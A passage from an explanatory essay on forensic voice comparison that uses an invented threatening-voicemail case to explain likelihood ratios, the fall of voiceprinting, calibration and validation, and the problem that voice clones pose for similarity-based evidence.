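# Similarity to Genuine Samples as Evidence When the Forger Optimizes for Similarity

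## Comparing a disputed recording with samples of a known voice

Forensic speaker comparison, also called forensic voice comparison, examines a recording whose speaker is in dispute alongside recordings of a known person to help a court decide whether the same person speaks in both. It uses a very common method of tracing where something came from, which is to compare it with genuine samples and treat resemblance as evidence of a shared origin. Handwriting examiners do this with signatures and art historians with brushwork. The method is harder to defend when the maker of the disputed item tried to make it resemble the samples. This problem is now acute in speaker comparison because almost anyone can produce synthetic speech in another person's voice.

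In an invented case, a landlord finds a twenty-second voicemail from a withheld number in which a man, almost shouting, threatens to burn down her house unless she drops a lawsuit. The police suspect her former tenant, the defendant in that lawsuit, who denies making the call. They have a recording of their forty-minute interview with him, and he has posted several videos online to advertise his plumbing business. The voicemail is the questioned recording, the one whose origin is in dispute. The interview and the videos are known recordings, which both sides accept as the tenant's genuine speech. Cases of this kind are fairly ordinary. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (Malinka, Firc and colleagues, 2026) lists a threat left on voicemail among the recordings on which a prosecution may rely.

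### Ear, measurement and software

The *Standard Guide to the Forensic Speaker Recognition Landscape* (2024), from the US forensic standards body OSAC, surveys the field. Most of the methods it covers use listening, acoustic measurement, software or a mixture of these.

The examiner listens for pronunciation, intonation, speaking rate, voice quality, choice of words, and habits such as where the speaker pauses or says "um". Accent matters most when it differs, because few people speak two regional dialects. If the caller sounds Scottish and the tenant Welsh, they are probably two men. Much of this rests on the examiner's judgment. *Introduction to Forensic Voice Comparison* (Morrison and Enzinger, 2019) describes a procedure called blind grouping, which some practitioners use to test that judgment. One examiner cuts up the voicemail, the interview and recordings of other men who sound broadly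 similar. A second examiner, who does not know how many speakers there are, sorts the pieces by speaker. Any mistakes with the other men's recordings indicate roughly how far to trust the sorting.

Acoustic measurement quantifies some of what listeners hear. Examiners usually measure the fundamental frequency, which listeners hear as pitch, and the formants, which are peaks in a vowel's spectrum that depend partly on the length of the speaker's vocal tract. Both also vary for reasons unrelated to identity. Formants distinguish one vowel from another, so the examiner has to compare like vowels or average over a long stretch of speech. Pitch rises when people raise their voices, which complicates this comparison because the caller was nearly shouting and the tenant, in his interview, was not. Telephones also distort speech. A traditional line carries roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz and alters formants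 near the bottom of that range.

Voice-comparison software first measures the shape of the sound spectrum at short intervals, typically every 10 milliseconds. A neural network then condenses these measurements into a single list of numbers, called the speaker embedding. According to *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), developers train such a network to tell apart the people in a large collection of recordings, then usually take the embedding from one of its inner layers. No single number has an everyday meaning such as "deep" or "nasal". The list is useful because recordings of one person tend to produce similar lists.

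To compare the voicemail with the interview, the program computes a similarity score from their two embeddings. A common choice, and the one that Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, apply to eleven speech models, is the cosine:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the embeddings, a · b is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, and |a| is the length of a. The cosine is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, and some systems replace the cosine with a more elaborate scoring model, but they still produce one number per pair of recordings.

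A high similarity score does not establish that two recordings are of the same person. Yang and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers recovered the words spoken, the transmission channel and the length of the recording from embeddings meant to capture the speaker. One person's recordings therefore produce a range of embeddings, which can overlap with another person's. This is part of the reason specialists reject the old idea of a "voiceprint" as distinctive as a fingerprint. Practitioners also seldom rely on software alone. In a 2019 survey of 39 practitioners that Yang and colleagues cite, about 41% used automatic systems, and all of those combined the software with human analysis.

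### The likelihood ratio

Even a close resemblance between the voicemail and the interview is weak evidence that the tenant was the caller if a great many men sound like that. The examiner therefore needs to know both how similar the recordings are and how typical their shared properties are in the relevant population, which is the people who could have been the caller if the tenant was not. That population might be adult men who speak English with the accent heard on the message.

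The likelihood ratio (LR) puts similarity and typicality together. It is the probability of the evidence if one proposition is true, divided by its probability if a competing proposition is true:

LR = p(evidence | the tenant spoke) / p(evidence | some other man from the relevant population spoke)

Morrison and Enzinger work through an example with simulated data, using only average pitch. The questioned recording has an average pitch of 99 hertz. They take 100 recordings of the known speaker and one recording from each of 1,000 other men, and estimate how densely each set falls between 90 and 100 hertz. The density is 0.0360 for the known speaker and 0.0066 for men in general. The ratio is 5.45, so an average pitch in that range is about five and a half times as probable if the known speaker produced the recording as if a randomly chosen man did.

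The LR depends on the model as well as on the recordings. The same data give 3.57 with bands 5 hertz wide, 3.00 with bands 1 hertz wide, and 3.12 with smooth bell curves in place of bands. The LR depends even more on the population. If the known speaker's bell curve and the 99 hertz measurement stay the same but the average pitch of the other men is 10 hertz higher, a low voice becomes rarer and the LR rises to 6.68. If their average is 10 hertz lower, the LR drops to 1.88. Morrison and Enzinger also describe what happens when an examiner uses the wrong population altogether. If two recordings of men at 120 hertz are compared with a sample of women, the shared pitch looks rare and the LR is large, but it is irrelevant because women are not plausible alternative speakers.

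With software, the evidence is usually a similarity score rather than pitch. *Bayesian Strategies for Likelihood Ratio Computation in Forensic Voice Comparison* (2019) defines the same ratio for scores as the probability density of the observed score if the questioned recording comes from the suspect, divided by its density if it does not. To estimate the two densities, an examiner needs scores from many pairs of recordings of known origin, some from the same speaker and some from different speakers. Converting raw scores into usable likelihood ratios this way is called calibration.

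The court then has to combine the LR with everything else it knows. The rule for doing so is Bayes' theorem in its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR

Morrison and Enzinger's illustration uses an island of 101 inhabitants. If the landlord's voicemail came from that island, and the court, before hearing any evidence, regarded the tenant as no more likely than anyone else there to have left it, the prior odds would be 1 to 100. An LR of 5 would make the posterior odds 5 to 100, or 1 to 20, a probability of just under 5%. If the caller were plainly a man and half of the other islanders were women, the prior odds would be 1 to 50, and the same LR would give a probability of about 9%. If other evidence had already made the odds even, the same LR would give a probability of about 83%.

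The examiner reported the same figure each time. An LR of 5 does not mean that the tenant is five times as likely to have made the call as not, and no LR, however large, is the probability that the suspect spoke. Confusing the probability of the evidence given a proposition with the probability of the proposition given the evidence is a common error called the prosecutor's fallacy. Examiners who follow the LR framework leave the prior odds to the court. Those odds depend on the lawsuit, the tenant's alibi, the phone records and the other evidence at trial, and if an examiner also considered these, the court might count them twice.

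### Voice clones

A voice clone is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person. The user gives a program a sample of the person's voice and some text, and the program speaks the text in that voice. Fortune (2024) quoted the Berkeley professor Hany Farid as saying that anyone could upload 30 seconds of speech, perhaps from a voicemail or a social media post, to an online service that was free or cost a few dollars a month. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer model that needs only three seconds of audio, so the tenant's plumbing videos would be more than enough. The Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba built the model and has released it for anyone to download. One of its two cloning methods starts by computing a speaker embedding from the sample, as examiners' software does, but uses its own network to do so.

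Voice clones often fool listeners, but not always. Tang and Groh played pairs of recordings to 1,290 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking. Listeners answered "same" 69% of the time for two genuine recordings of one speaker, 59% when the second recording was a clone of the first speaker, and 26% for genuine recordings of two different people. So the clones were nearly as convincing as the real speakers, who were themselves less convincing than one might expect. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues played three listeners a genuine clip from a meeting and a Qwen3-TTS clone speaking the same words, and asked them to pick the real one. The listeners picked the clone in 27% to 36% of trials, depending on the cloning method, whereas guessing would give about 50%. The panel was small, and its task was easier than the landlord's, because she has no genuine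 recording of the tenant making the same threat.

### Three explanations of a close resemblance

Suppose the examiner finds that the voicemail closely resembles the tenant's known recordings. The caller may have been the tenant, or another man who has a similar voice or was mimicking him. Somebody may also have fed the tenant's videos to a cloning program and typed out the threat.

Courts already hear all three explanations. *Evidence Sufficient to Demonstrate that Audio Recording Was Not a Deepfake* (Berman 2026) describes *Burnley v. Valentin*, which a federal court in Virginia decided in March 2026. A caller who gave his name as Tyrone Jackson had made accusations about a man named Walburn to Walburn's employer. Walburn said the caller was his neighbor Burnley, who had signed a settlement that barred such calls. Burnley answered that the voice was someone else's or an AI clone of his own.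 The court found against him, noting that he had declined to deny the call under oath and had previously sworn to making nearly identical accusations to Walburn's former employer. It also relied on Walburn's recognition of the voice, which "sounds exactly like him". Walburn based this on two or three conversations some years earlier and on hearing Burnley outside from time to time. His recognition is some evidence against another caller but very little against a clone, because a competent clone would also sound exactly like Burnley. To reject the cloning claim, the court needed the evidence that did not depend on the sound of the voice.

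A forensic examiner's LR has the same limitation. The ordinary comparison weighs only two propositions, that the suspect spoke and that some other person from the relevant population spoke. That population is human, and the sample representing it consists of people talking in their own voices. As Malinka and colleagues point out, the ratio does not test whether a human produced the speech. A large LR for the landlord's voicemail would count against a stranger who merely sounds like the tenant, but it would not help the court choose between the tenant and a machine imitating him. Yang and colleagues conclude that where cloning is a plausible explanation, whoever interprets the voice evidence has to consider it alongside the other two. Cloning is at least possible in the landlord's case, because the videos are public and the tenant has an opponent in court.

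The same difficulty can arise outside voice comparison, wherever there is a reference that people accept as genuine, a measure of how closely something resembles it, and a party that may be trying to raise that measure. Such a party is an optimizing forger, meaning any person or training process that adjusts a fake to bring it closer to the genuine samples, with or without intent to deceive. The *VoxCPM2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes another voice-cloning model, evaluates the model partly by the cosine similarity between speaker embeddings taken from a network built for speaker verification. The developers want their product to sound like the customer, and their work toward that goal raises the same kind of score that an examiner would compute for the voicemail.

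## From voiceprints to likelihood ratios

Many courts accepted voiceprinting, an early voice comparison method that relied on resemblance alone. It failed even without a forger, because one person's speech varies between recordings and different people can sound alike. Forensic voice examiners began using likelihood ratios partly because of that failure, although many laboratories still do not use them.

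### The rise and fall of the voiceprint

A spectrogram is a picture of speech that shows the acoustic energy at each frequency over time. Bell Telephone Laboratories developed the machine that draws it, and during the Second World War researchers there considered using spectrograms to recognize speakers in intercepted enemy radio traffic. Two of them, C.H.G. Gray and G.A. Kopp, set out a method in a classified 1944 report titled "Voice Print Identification". Yang and colleagues describe the report using archival material that Braun published in *From Visible Speech to Voiceprints* (2019).

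Gray and Kopp called their work preliminary and expected one man's spectrograms to change with the microphone, the transmission, his emotional state and any attempt at disguise. They wanted to keep files of known enemy speakers, find the closest spectrogram to each new intercept, and then check it by ear. They also proposed counting how often particular speech characteristics occurred in the relevant populations, because a similarity that many speakers share is less informative than an uncommon one. The counts might eventually support a table of probabilities. Their reasoning is the idea of typicality, decades before voice examiners had a working statistical method for it. No surviving record shows that anyone tested the procedure successfully. The report gave no error rates and stayed secret until 1960.

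In 1962 another Bell researcher, Lawrence Kersta, promoted a much simpler procedure. The examiner compared spectrograms of the same ten common words by eye to judge whether one person had spoken them. Kersta no longer thought listening necessary, and he largely dropped the earlier concern with recording conditions and population frequencies. He reported 99.65% correct identifications. *"Voiceprint" springs eternal*, a Language Log blog post, quotes a May 1962 newspaper story in which a Bell researcher said voiceprints might prove almost as effective as fingerprints.

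Kersta's experiments were closed-set, meaning that the true speaker was always among the candidates, and the recordings of each speaker dated from about the same time. An examiner in such a test only has to pick the closest match. In the landlord's case, the caller may be a man the police have never recorded, in which case the closest match would be innocent.

Kersta defended his method in *People v. King* (1968), where he claimed it was as accurate as fingerprinting. Seven defense witnesses from relevant fields opposed him. One, Louis Gerstman, had monitored his work at Bell and testified that the tests were neither reliable nor valid. Another, Ralph Vanderslice, presented experiments in which the same speaker, without trying to disguise his voice, produced substantially different spectrograms under different conditions. Kersta had also run tests with voice mimics, which the phonetician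 Peter Ladefoged compared to parlor tricks. Kersta admitted that his process was an art and his opinion entirely subjective. The appellate court held that the method was not certain enough to be used as identification evidence where a defendant's life or liberty might be at stake.

The Acoustical Society of America's committee on speech communication asked several of its members to review the question. In *Speaker Identification by Speech Spectrograms*, Bolt, Denes and colleagues (1970) rejected the analogy with fingerprints because the same speaker could produce visibly different patterns for the same words, and different speakers could produce similar ones. They also pointed out that error rates varied widely with the task, the speech material and the experimental conditions.

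A team at Michigan State University then ran the largest test of the method, training 29 examiners and evaluating 34,996 comparisons. In conditions meant to resemble casework, examiners who had to reach a decision had a false identification rate of about 6% and a false elimination rate of about 13%. The team estimated that these rates would have fallen to about 2% and 5% if examiners could have declined to decide when unsure, but they would then have decided only 74% of the comparisons. In a later survey of 2,000 comparisons by FBI examiners, the corresponding rates were 0.31% and 0.53%, but the examiners reached decisions in only 34.8% of comparisons. Such low error rates depend partly on setting the hard comparisons aside. A false identification rate of 6% is high when there are many possible speakers. At that rate, an examiner who compared the landlord's voicemail with each of 100 innocent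 islanders would identify about six of them as the caller.

Courts disagreed about whether to admit such evidence. Morrison and Thompson (2017), in *Assessing the Admissibility of a New Generation of Forensic Voice Comparison Testimony*, cite a count of published US rulings from 1967 to 1999 in which judges admitted voice comparison testimony 22 times and excluded it 15 times. In 1975 a federal appeals court warned that the word "voiceprint" made the method seem more certain than the evidence justified. Maine's highest court admitted such testimony in 1978 and treated the scientific doubts as a question of how much weight it deserved.

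The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the dispute in 1979. It concluded that neither theory nor representative data adequately supported the method's assumptions about how much one speaker's voice varies and how much different speakers' voices overlap, and it urged great caution in court. The FBI then stopped presenting spectrographic comparisons at trial but used them in investigations until 2011. In *United States v. Angleton* (2003), a federal judge excluded the method after an extensive hearing. As of 2017, Morrison and Thompson knew of no later reported case in which the method had survived a challenge under the same federal standard.

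### Variation within a speaker and overlap between speakers

A person's fingerprints stay much the same for life, but someone who tries to say a sentence the same way twice will still produce measurably different sounds. Circumstances cause larger changes. In a flight-simulator experiment reviewed by Yang and colleagues, people spoke louder and at a higher pitch as their mental workload rose. Tiredness, dehydration and respiratory infections also alter the voice. Age and the people someone talks to change it over decades. Queen Elizabeth II's vowels in her Christmas broadcasts moved toward a more mainstream pronunciation between the 1950s and the early 1970s.

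People can also change their voices on purpose. Some disguise them by whispering, speaking in falsetto or putting on an accent. Studies of transgender women have found that structured training can alter both pitch and formants, though formants might seem fixed by anatomy. Anatomy and long habit still limit how much speakers can change, but a recording captures how a person spoke on a particular occasion.

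Voices still carry much information about identity. A measurement helps to tell speakers apart when it varies much more between people than within one person. Average pitch alone is of limited use for telling men apart, because each man's average varies enough to overlap with other men's. Poor or mismatched recordings increase the overlap.

Modern software has produced error rates similar to those Kersta reported. Yang and colleagues cite a system with an equal error rate of 0.39% on a standard benchmark, which means that at one threshold it wrongly accepted 0.39% of different-speaker pairs and wrongly rejected the same share of same-speaker pairs. The software is far better than visual comparison of spectrograms, and the benchmark, unlike Kersta's closed-set experiments, includes trials in which the right answer is that the speakers differ. But the figure applies to the benchmark's recordings,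 so it can't be used as the error rate for comparing a twenty-second voicemail with a police interview.

### Two equally similar pairs

Different people can have similar voices, so an examiner who reports only that two recordings "match", or that one is "consistent with" the defendant's voice, leaves out half of what the court needs, which is how common that similarity is among other speakers. Morrison and Thompson give the example of a suspect who is blond, like the offender. They guess that 80% of people in Stockholm are blond and 1% in Beijing, so the same resemblance gives a likelihood ratio of 1.25 in Stockholm and 100 in Beijing.

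The same thing happens within one population when some voices are more common than others. Suppose men's average pitches are normally distributed around 120 hertz with a standard deviation of 20 hertz, and each man's average pitch varies between recordings with a standard deviation of 10 hertz. The average pitch in recordings of randomly chosen men then has a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or about 22.4 hertz. These figures are invented, but they keep the proportions of a simulation in *Score based procedures for the calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (Morrison and Enzinger, 2018).

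In one case, the known speaker and the questioned recording both have an average pitch of 120 hertz. In another, both average 160 hertz. The two pairs are equally similar, and the numerator of the likelihood ratio, the probability density if the known man spoke, is 0.0399 in both. The denominator, the density for men in general, is 0.0178 at 120 hertz but only 0.0036 at 160 hertz, because few men speak that high. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2.2 for the common pitch and 11.1 for the rare one.

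An examiner could instead use only the difference between the pitches. For one man, that difference has a standard deviation of 10 hertz. For two randomly chosen men, it has a standard deviation of √(20² + 20² + 10²), or 30 hertz. A difference of zero is therefore three times as probable for one man as for two, and the examiner would report an LR of 3 in both cases.

| Known speaker's average | Questioned recording | LR from the pitches themselves | LR from the difference alone |
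|---|---|---|---|
| 120 Hz | 120 Hz | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 160 Hz | 160 Hz | 11.1 | 3.0 |
| 160 Hz | 150 Hz | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 160 Hz | 170 Hz | 16.5 | 1.9 |

The difference alone overstates the evidence against the man with the ordinary voice and understates it against the man with the unusual one. The most similar recording does not always give the largest LR. In the last row, a recording 10 hertz from the known speaker's average is stronger evidence than an exact match, because at 170 hertz the recording is somewhat less probable if he spoke but much less probable if some other man did.

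### The dispute over similarity scores

This is why Morrison and Enzinger reject scores that measure similarity alone. Calibration cannot fix them, because if both exact matches get the same score, any rule for converting scores into likelihood ratios will give them the same ratio. The software has to account for how common each voice is when it computes the score.

They tested this by simulation, where they could calculate the true likelihood ratios. They drew 1,000 sets of training data, each with 300 simulated sources, and compared the results of several procedures with the true values. Scores based only on similarity gave likelihood ratios far from the true values, with the same pattern for a typical source as for an unusual one. Scores that also took typicality into account came much closer.

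The two researchers then tested both procedures on recordings that reflected the conditions of a real case, which involved a telephone call with office noise and a police interview in a reverberant room. They measured performance with a penalty called Cllr, where lower is better. A system that always reports an LR of 1, which gives the court no information, scores exactly 1. The similarity-only procedure scored 1.018, slightly worse than providing no information, and the one that included typicality scored 0.415.

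Not everyone accepts that such scores should be banned. Vergeer (2026), in *From specific-source feature-based to common-source score-based likelihood-ratio systems*, argues that every class of system he studied improves on the prior odds alone if it is well calibrated. The best systems are generally the hardest to build, so an examiner with little data may have to choose between a weaker system and none. *Common or specific source, features or scores* (2024) similarly argues that the choice of likelihood ratio depends on the available information, and that scores can be usable in practice.

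This point has some merit. In the pitch example, an LR of 3 is correct for someone who knows only that the two averages are identical. But an examiner who has the recordings knows more, and the man with the ordinary voice could fairly object to a figure that ignores how ordinary it is. Morrison and Enzinger add that the similarity-only LR concerns pairs of recordings from randomly chosen speakers, whereas the court is asking about this tenant and this voicemail.

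The two sides disagree less about which method to use when there is enough data. Morrison (2025), in *Taking account of typicality in calculation of likelihood ratios*, usually recommends a common-source method, which considers whether the two recordings come from one member of the relevant population or from two. It uses the recordings' measured properties, so it takes into account how rare those properties are, and it needs less material from the suspect than a model built specifically for him. Vergeer also finds that common-source systems based on measured properties perform well and need only a fairly modest amount of data.

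The dispute matters for current software because the cosine score depends only on the two recordings' embeddings, not on anyone else's voice. A network trained on thousands of voices might place common and rare ones in ways that affect the cosine, but Vergeer notes that it is unknown how, or perhaps whether, rarity affects the result in neural-network systems.

### The turn to likelihood ratios

DNA examiners adopted likelihood ratios in the mid-1990s. Voice examiners began to follow around 2000, when speaker-recognition software already made a rough version of the comparison they needed. Yang and colleagues describe a method from that year in which developers model the speech of a large background population and adapt that model to a particular speaker. The software compares how well the two models fit a new recording, so the score reflects typicality as well as similarity. But engineers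 mostly used these scores to accept or reject a claimed identity, and seldom chose the background speakers to suit a particular legal case.

Some practitioners adopted only part of the likelihood-ratio approach. Under a 2007 position statement from a group in the United Kingdom, the examiner first judged whether the recordings were consistent with one speaker and, if they were, how distinctive the shared features were. This takes typicality into account, but Morrison and Thompson object that any "match" stage creates a cliff edge, since two recordings that differ negligibly can fall on opposite sides of the line and lead to very different conclusions.

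Morrison named the change in his 2009 paper "Forensic Voice Comparison and the Paradigm Shift". In the new paradigm, as he and Enzinger later summarized it, examiners report likelihood ratios, calculate them from relevant data with measurements and statistical models, and test the system under conditions like those of the case. Also in 2009, an association of forensic laboratories issued standards for evaluative opinions, and in 2011 a position statement supporting the likelihood-ratio framework drew 31 signatories. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) recommended likelihood ratios across forensic disciplines in 2015 and supported a separate guideline for speaker-recognition software. A consensus on how to validate voice comparison systems followed in 2021.

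Morrison and Enzinger, in *A New Paradigm for the Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, describe a case from this period. The police had 46 seconds of usable speech from a call to a financial institution's call center, and a recorded interview with a suspect. The caller was plainly an adult man speaking Australian English, but the researchers narrowed the relevant population further because they had received the recordings only because a police officer thought the two voices sounded alike. Most Australian men would not have passed that screening, so comparing the suspect with all of them would have made the resemblance look rarer than it was. They therefore had listeners similar to the officer select from a database the men who sounded enough like the caller to have raised the same suspicion.

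They obtained an LR of 343. In their report, they told the court that the acoustic properties of the call were about 350 times as probable if the speaker was the defendant as if he was another man from that population, whereas Kersta would have declared an identification. Because the estimate was uncertain, they also gave a range, and they were 99% sure that the true figure was at least 25.

### Uneven adoption

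An INTERPOL survey of police forces about speaker identification, published in 2016, received 91 responses from 69 countries. Spectrographic methods, with or without listening, were the most common in Africa, Asia, the Middle East, and South and Central America, nearly four decades after the National Research Council's warning. European respondents most often combined listening with acoustic measurement, and North American respondents most often used software under human supervision.

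Practitioners may not know how unusual their own methods are. Gold and French (2019), in *International Practices in Forensic Speaker Comparisons Second Survey*, observe that members of the same professional associations can be unaware of the procedures their colleagues use day to day. Their respondents came from 23 countries and still expressed conclusions in several different ways.

Europe has gone furthest toward a shared framework, through ENFSI, but its laboratories do not all use the same method. ENFSI's 2022 manual for examiners who combine listening and measurement states that the method depends partly on the laboratory and the jurisdiction, and that no scale of conclusions is universal. Australia and New Zealand have similar guidance for forensic science in general, which allows examiners to report the LR as a number or in words. An Australian court has heard voice evidence reported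 as an LR.

The United States has no national rule favoring likelihood ratios. Federal courts require expert methods to be reliable but do not prescribe one for voices, and OSAC's 2024 guide does not promote any method or framework over another. Vergeer describes acceptance of likelihood ratios in the United States as partial and contested, in contrast to most of Europe.

In China, examiners who follow the Ministry of Public Security's 2017 standard compare "voiceprint features" by ear and by spectrogram, then choose among five conclusions ranging from identification to exclusion. The Ministry of Justice's 2021 standard is broadly similar. Chinese researchers have criticized voiceprinting and developed their own likelihood-ratio methods.

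Official descriptions elsewhere are closer to Kersta's. According to Yang and colleagues, police in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh call their method of speaker identification spectrographic, and the forensic laboratories of Maharashtra say the voice has unique characteristics "akin to a fingerprint". Japan's National Research Institute of Police Science describes comparing computer-generated voiceprints of offender and suspect as a way to identify an individual. In the United States, judges have turned against the method, but a federal statute on identity fraud still lists a "voice print" as an example of unique biometric data.

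## How likelihood ratios are calibrated and validated

Speaker-comparison software will produce a likelihood ratio (LR) for any two recordings, even a threatening voicemail and an interview with a man who didn't leave it. Unless someone has checked how often the software gives a figure that high to recordings of different people, an LR of 343 is no better founded than one of Kersta's identifications, though it sounds more careful. Examiners check this by running the software on pairs of recordings whose speakers they know. Researchers have called for such tests, under the conditions of real cases, since the 1960s.

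### From two propositions to a number

*Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021) sets out the procedure for software that outputs numerical likelihood ratios. The examiner first chooses the two propositions and the relevant population, and should tell the court what they are, because they define the question that the likelihood ratio is used to answer.

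The examiner then gathers recordings of other people made under similar conditions, including background noise, room echo, telephone line, file format, recording length, and the speaker's mood, health and vocal effort. In each pair, one recording should resemble the voicemail and the other the interview. Ideally, the examiner would have recordings of about a hundred men with the right accent, each leaving a furious twenty-second voicemail and speaking calmly in a police interview on another day. The recordings should come from different days because a person's recordings tend to vary more as the time between them grows.

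Such a collection would be hard to find. An examiner can apply a phone network's compression to clean recordings but cannot turn calm speech into shouting. Whether the available recordings are close enough is a matter of judgment, and Morrison and colleagues recommend that the examiner say so in court. OSAC's *Essential scientific literature for human-supervised automatic approaches to forensic speaker recognition* (2021) argues that bias is less likely to affect this judgment if the examiner makes it without knowing how it will change the result.

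Next, the software computes a score for every pair. The scores must already take typicality into account, since calibration cannot add it later. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method for telling two classes apart, then converts them into likelihood ratios with a straight line:

log LR = a + b × score

The examiner knows which calibration pairs come from the same speaker, and the method finds the values of *a* and *b* that best fit this known information. Changing *a* multiplies every LR by the same factor, which helps if the LRs are all too large or all too small. Changing *b* stretches or compresses their range, which helps if they are too extreme or too close to 1.

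As the last step before comparing the voicemail with the interview, the examiner tests the calibrated system on speakers whose voices were not used to train it. New recordings of the training speakers are not suitable, because testing on familiar voices makes the system look better than it is. If speakers are scarce, the examiner can use cross-validation, which allows every recording to be used for both calibration and testing. To test two recordings of speaker A, the examiner calibrates on all the pairs that do not involve A. To test A against B, the examiner leaves out every pair that involves either of them.

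### Good sorting, exaggerated evidence

Discrimination is how well a system separates same-speaker pairs from different-speaker pairs. A system can discriminate well and still be badly calibrated, meaning its likelihood ratios overstate or understate the strength of the evidence.

Suppose an examiner tests software on 100 same-speaker pairs and 100 different-speaker pairs, and it reports an LR of either 1,000 or 1/1,000 for each pair. It reports 1,000 for 90 of the same-speaker pairs and 10 of the different-speaker pairs, and 1/1,000 for the rest. It has sorted 90% of the pairs correctly, but it reported 1,000 only nine times as often for same-speaker pairs as for different-speaker pairs, so the true LR of that result is 9. If the landlord's court started from even odds, an LR of 1,000 would raise the probability that the tenant made the call to 99.9%, while an LR of 9 would raise it to 90%.

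Logistic regression would correct this with a = 0 and b ≈ 0.32, if the score is the logarithm of the software's own LR. An LR of 1,000 has a base-10 logarithm of 3, which the correction reduces to about 0.95, the logarithm of 9. The software would still sort 10% of the pairs wrongly, because a straight line with a positive slope keeps the pairs in the same order. A real examiner would test the correction on other speakers.

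### The log-likelihood-ratio cost

The log-likelihood-ratio cost, Cllr, penalizes both poor discrimination and poor calibration:

Cllr = ½ [mean of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-speaker pairs + mean of log₂(1 + LR) over different-speaker pairs]

With even prior odds, an LR of 10 gives the same-speaker proposition a probability of 10/11. If one person produced both recordings, the penalty is log₂(11/10), or 0.14. If two people produced them, the true proposition had a probability of only 1/11, and the penalty is log₂(11), or 3.46.

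| LR given by the system | Penalty if the speaker is the same | Penalty if the speakers differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 9.97 |
| 100 | 0.014 | 6.66 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 3.46 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/10 | 3.46 | 0.14 |
| 1/100 | 6.66 | 0.014 |

An uninformative system, which always gives an LR of 1, receives a penalty of log₂(2) = 1 for every pair, so its Cllr is 1.

In a hypothetical test with four pairs, a system gives LRs of 100 and 10 to the two same-speaker pairs, for an average penalty of 0.08. It gives 1/10 and, wrongly, 10 to the two different-speaker pairs, for an average penalty of 1.80. Cllr is 0.94, barely better than no information, although three of the four LRs support the correct hypothesis. Had the wrong LR been 3 instead of 10, Cllr would have been 0.57. Cllr weights the two averages equally, so the different-speaker pairs do not dominate, although any set of speakers yields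 far more of them.

The software that gave only LRs of 1,000 and 1/1,000 sorted 90% of the pairs correctly, but its Cllr is 0.998, so it is almost useless by this measure. Calibration lowers its Cllr to 0.47. If its LRs had been 10,000 and 1/10,000, its Cllr would have been 1.33, and a court would have done better to ignore them.

### How to read a Tippett plot

A single Cllr value could reflect many small errors or a few very large ones, so examiners also draw a Tippett plot, which shows every LR from the test. The horizontal axis gives the logarithm of the LR, so 0 stands for an LR of 1, 2 for 100 and −2 for 1/100. The curve rising to the right shows the proportion of same-speaker pairs with an LR at or below each value, and the curve rising to the left shows the proportion of different-speaker pairs with an LR at or above it.

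The heights of the curves at 0 show how often the system supported the wrong hypothesis. If the same-speaker curve is at 5% there, 5% of the same-speaker pairs received an LR of 1 or less. In a well-calibrated system, the curves cross near 0. If they cross well to the right, the LRs are generally too high, which would be unfair to the tenant in the landlord's case. Widely separated curves with shallow slopes indicate that the system discriminates well.

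Morrison and colleagues illustrate this with artificial results for 50 same-speaker and 200 different-speaker pairs. In the first plot, the curves are too steep and too far to the right, and Cllr is 1.068. After calibration, the curves for the same output cross near 0, and Cllr falls to 0.698. A better system, also calibrated, has flatter curves and a Cllr of 0.307.

The plot also allows a simple check on large LRs. A well-calibrated system gives an LR of 1,000 or more to at most about one in 1,000 different-speaker pairs, because it must give such values to same-speaker pairs at least 1,000 times as often, and that rate cannot exceed 100%. For the software that gave only two answers, the different-speaker curve would still be at 10% at an LR of 1,000. A reader who looked only at where the two curves met would miss this problem, because the curves would be symmetrical about 0.

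Finally, the examiner checks whether the LR from the case lies within the range of the test results. If the test produced values from 1/1,000 to 100 and the case produces 10,000, the most likely explanation is a mistake, such as using test recordings that do not reflect the conditions of the case. A value just beyond the range is acceptable.

### The 2021 consensus and its stopping rule

The 2021 statement came from a two-day meeting that the Netherlands Forensic Institute hosted in 2019 and a year of drafting afterwards. It has 13 authors and seven supporters, from universities, forensic laboratories and a prosecutor's office. They wanted to settle how well a system must perform before a court considers its output.

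Morrison and colleagues consider a Cllr of 1 the only logically justified threshold, because a well-calibrated system with any lower value provides some information. A weak but well-calibrated system mostly gives LRs near 1, and it is a fallacy to dismiss evidence for that reason. Three independent pieces of evidence about the same two propositions, each with an LR of 4, have a combined LR of 64. A Cllr below 1 does not prove good calibration, as the value of 0.998 above shows, so Morrison and colleagues want the examiner to inspect the Tippett plot as well. If the results are miscalibrated, the examiner should not compare the recordings in the case.

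They are equally strict about the test data. An examiner can validate a system in advance for common conditions, then judge whether a new case is similar enough to those conditions or falls between several earlier validations. If neither is true, the examiner has to find suitable recordings and run a new validation for that case. An examiner who can't rely on earlier validations or run a new one should stop before running the system on the questioned and known recordings.

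This rule could easily apply to the landlord's voicemail. If the examiner cannot find enough samples of men with the right accent shouting into a telephone, the court would get no LR from the software, however clear the voicemail is. But the statement has no legal force, and an examiner who ignored it would be bound only by the court's own rules on expert evidence.

### A validation for a call-center case

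*Validations of an alpha version of the E3 Forensic Speech Science System* (Weber, Enzinger and colleagues, 2022) describes tests designed around an Australian case. All the recordings were of mobile phone calls to call centers, and the speakers in question were women. The disputed calls varied in length and in how the call centers had compressed them.

First, one person marked which speech to use in the disputed calls and another did the same for the known recordings, so neither could form an opinion by listening closely to both. A third person checked both sets of markings, two months apart. The researchers removed any speech in which the woman raised her voice or sounded agitated, a rule that would exclude almost all of the landlord's voicemail.

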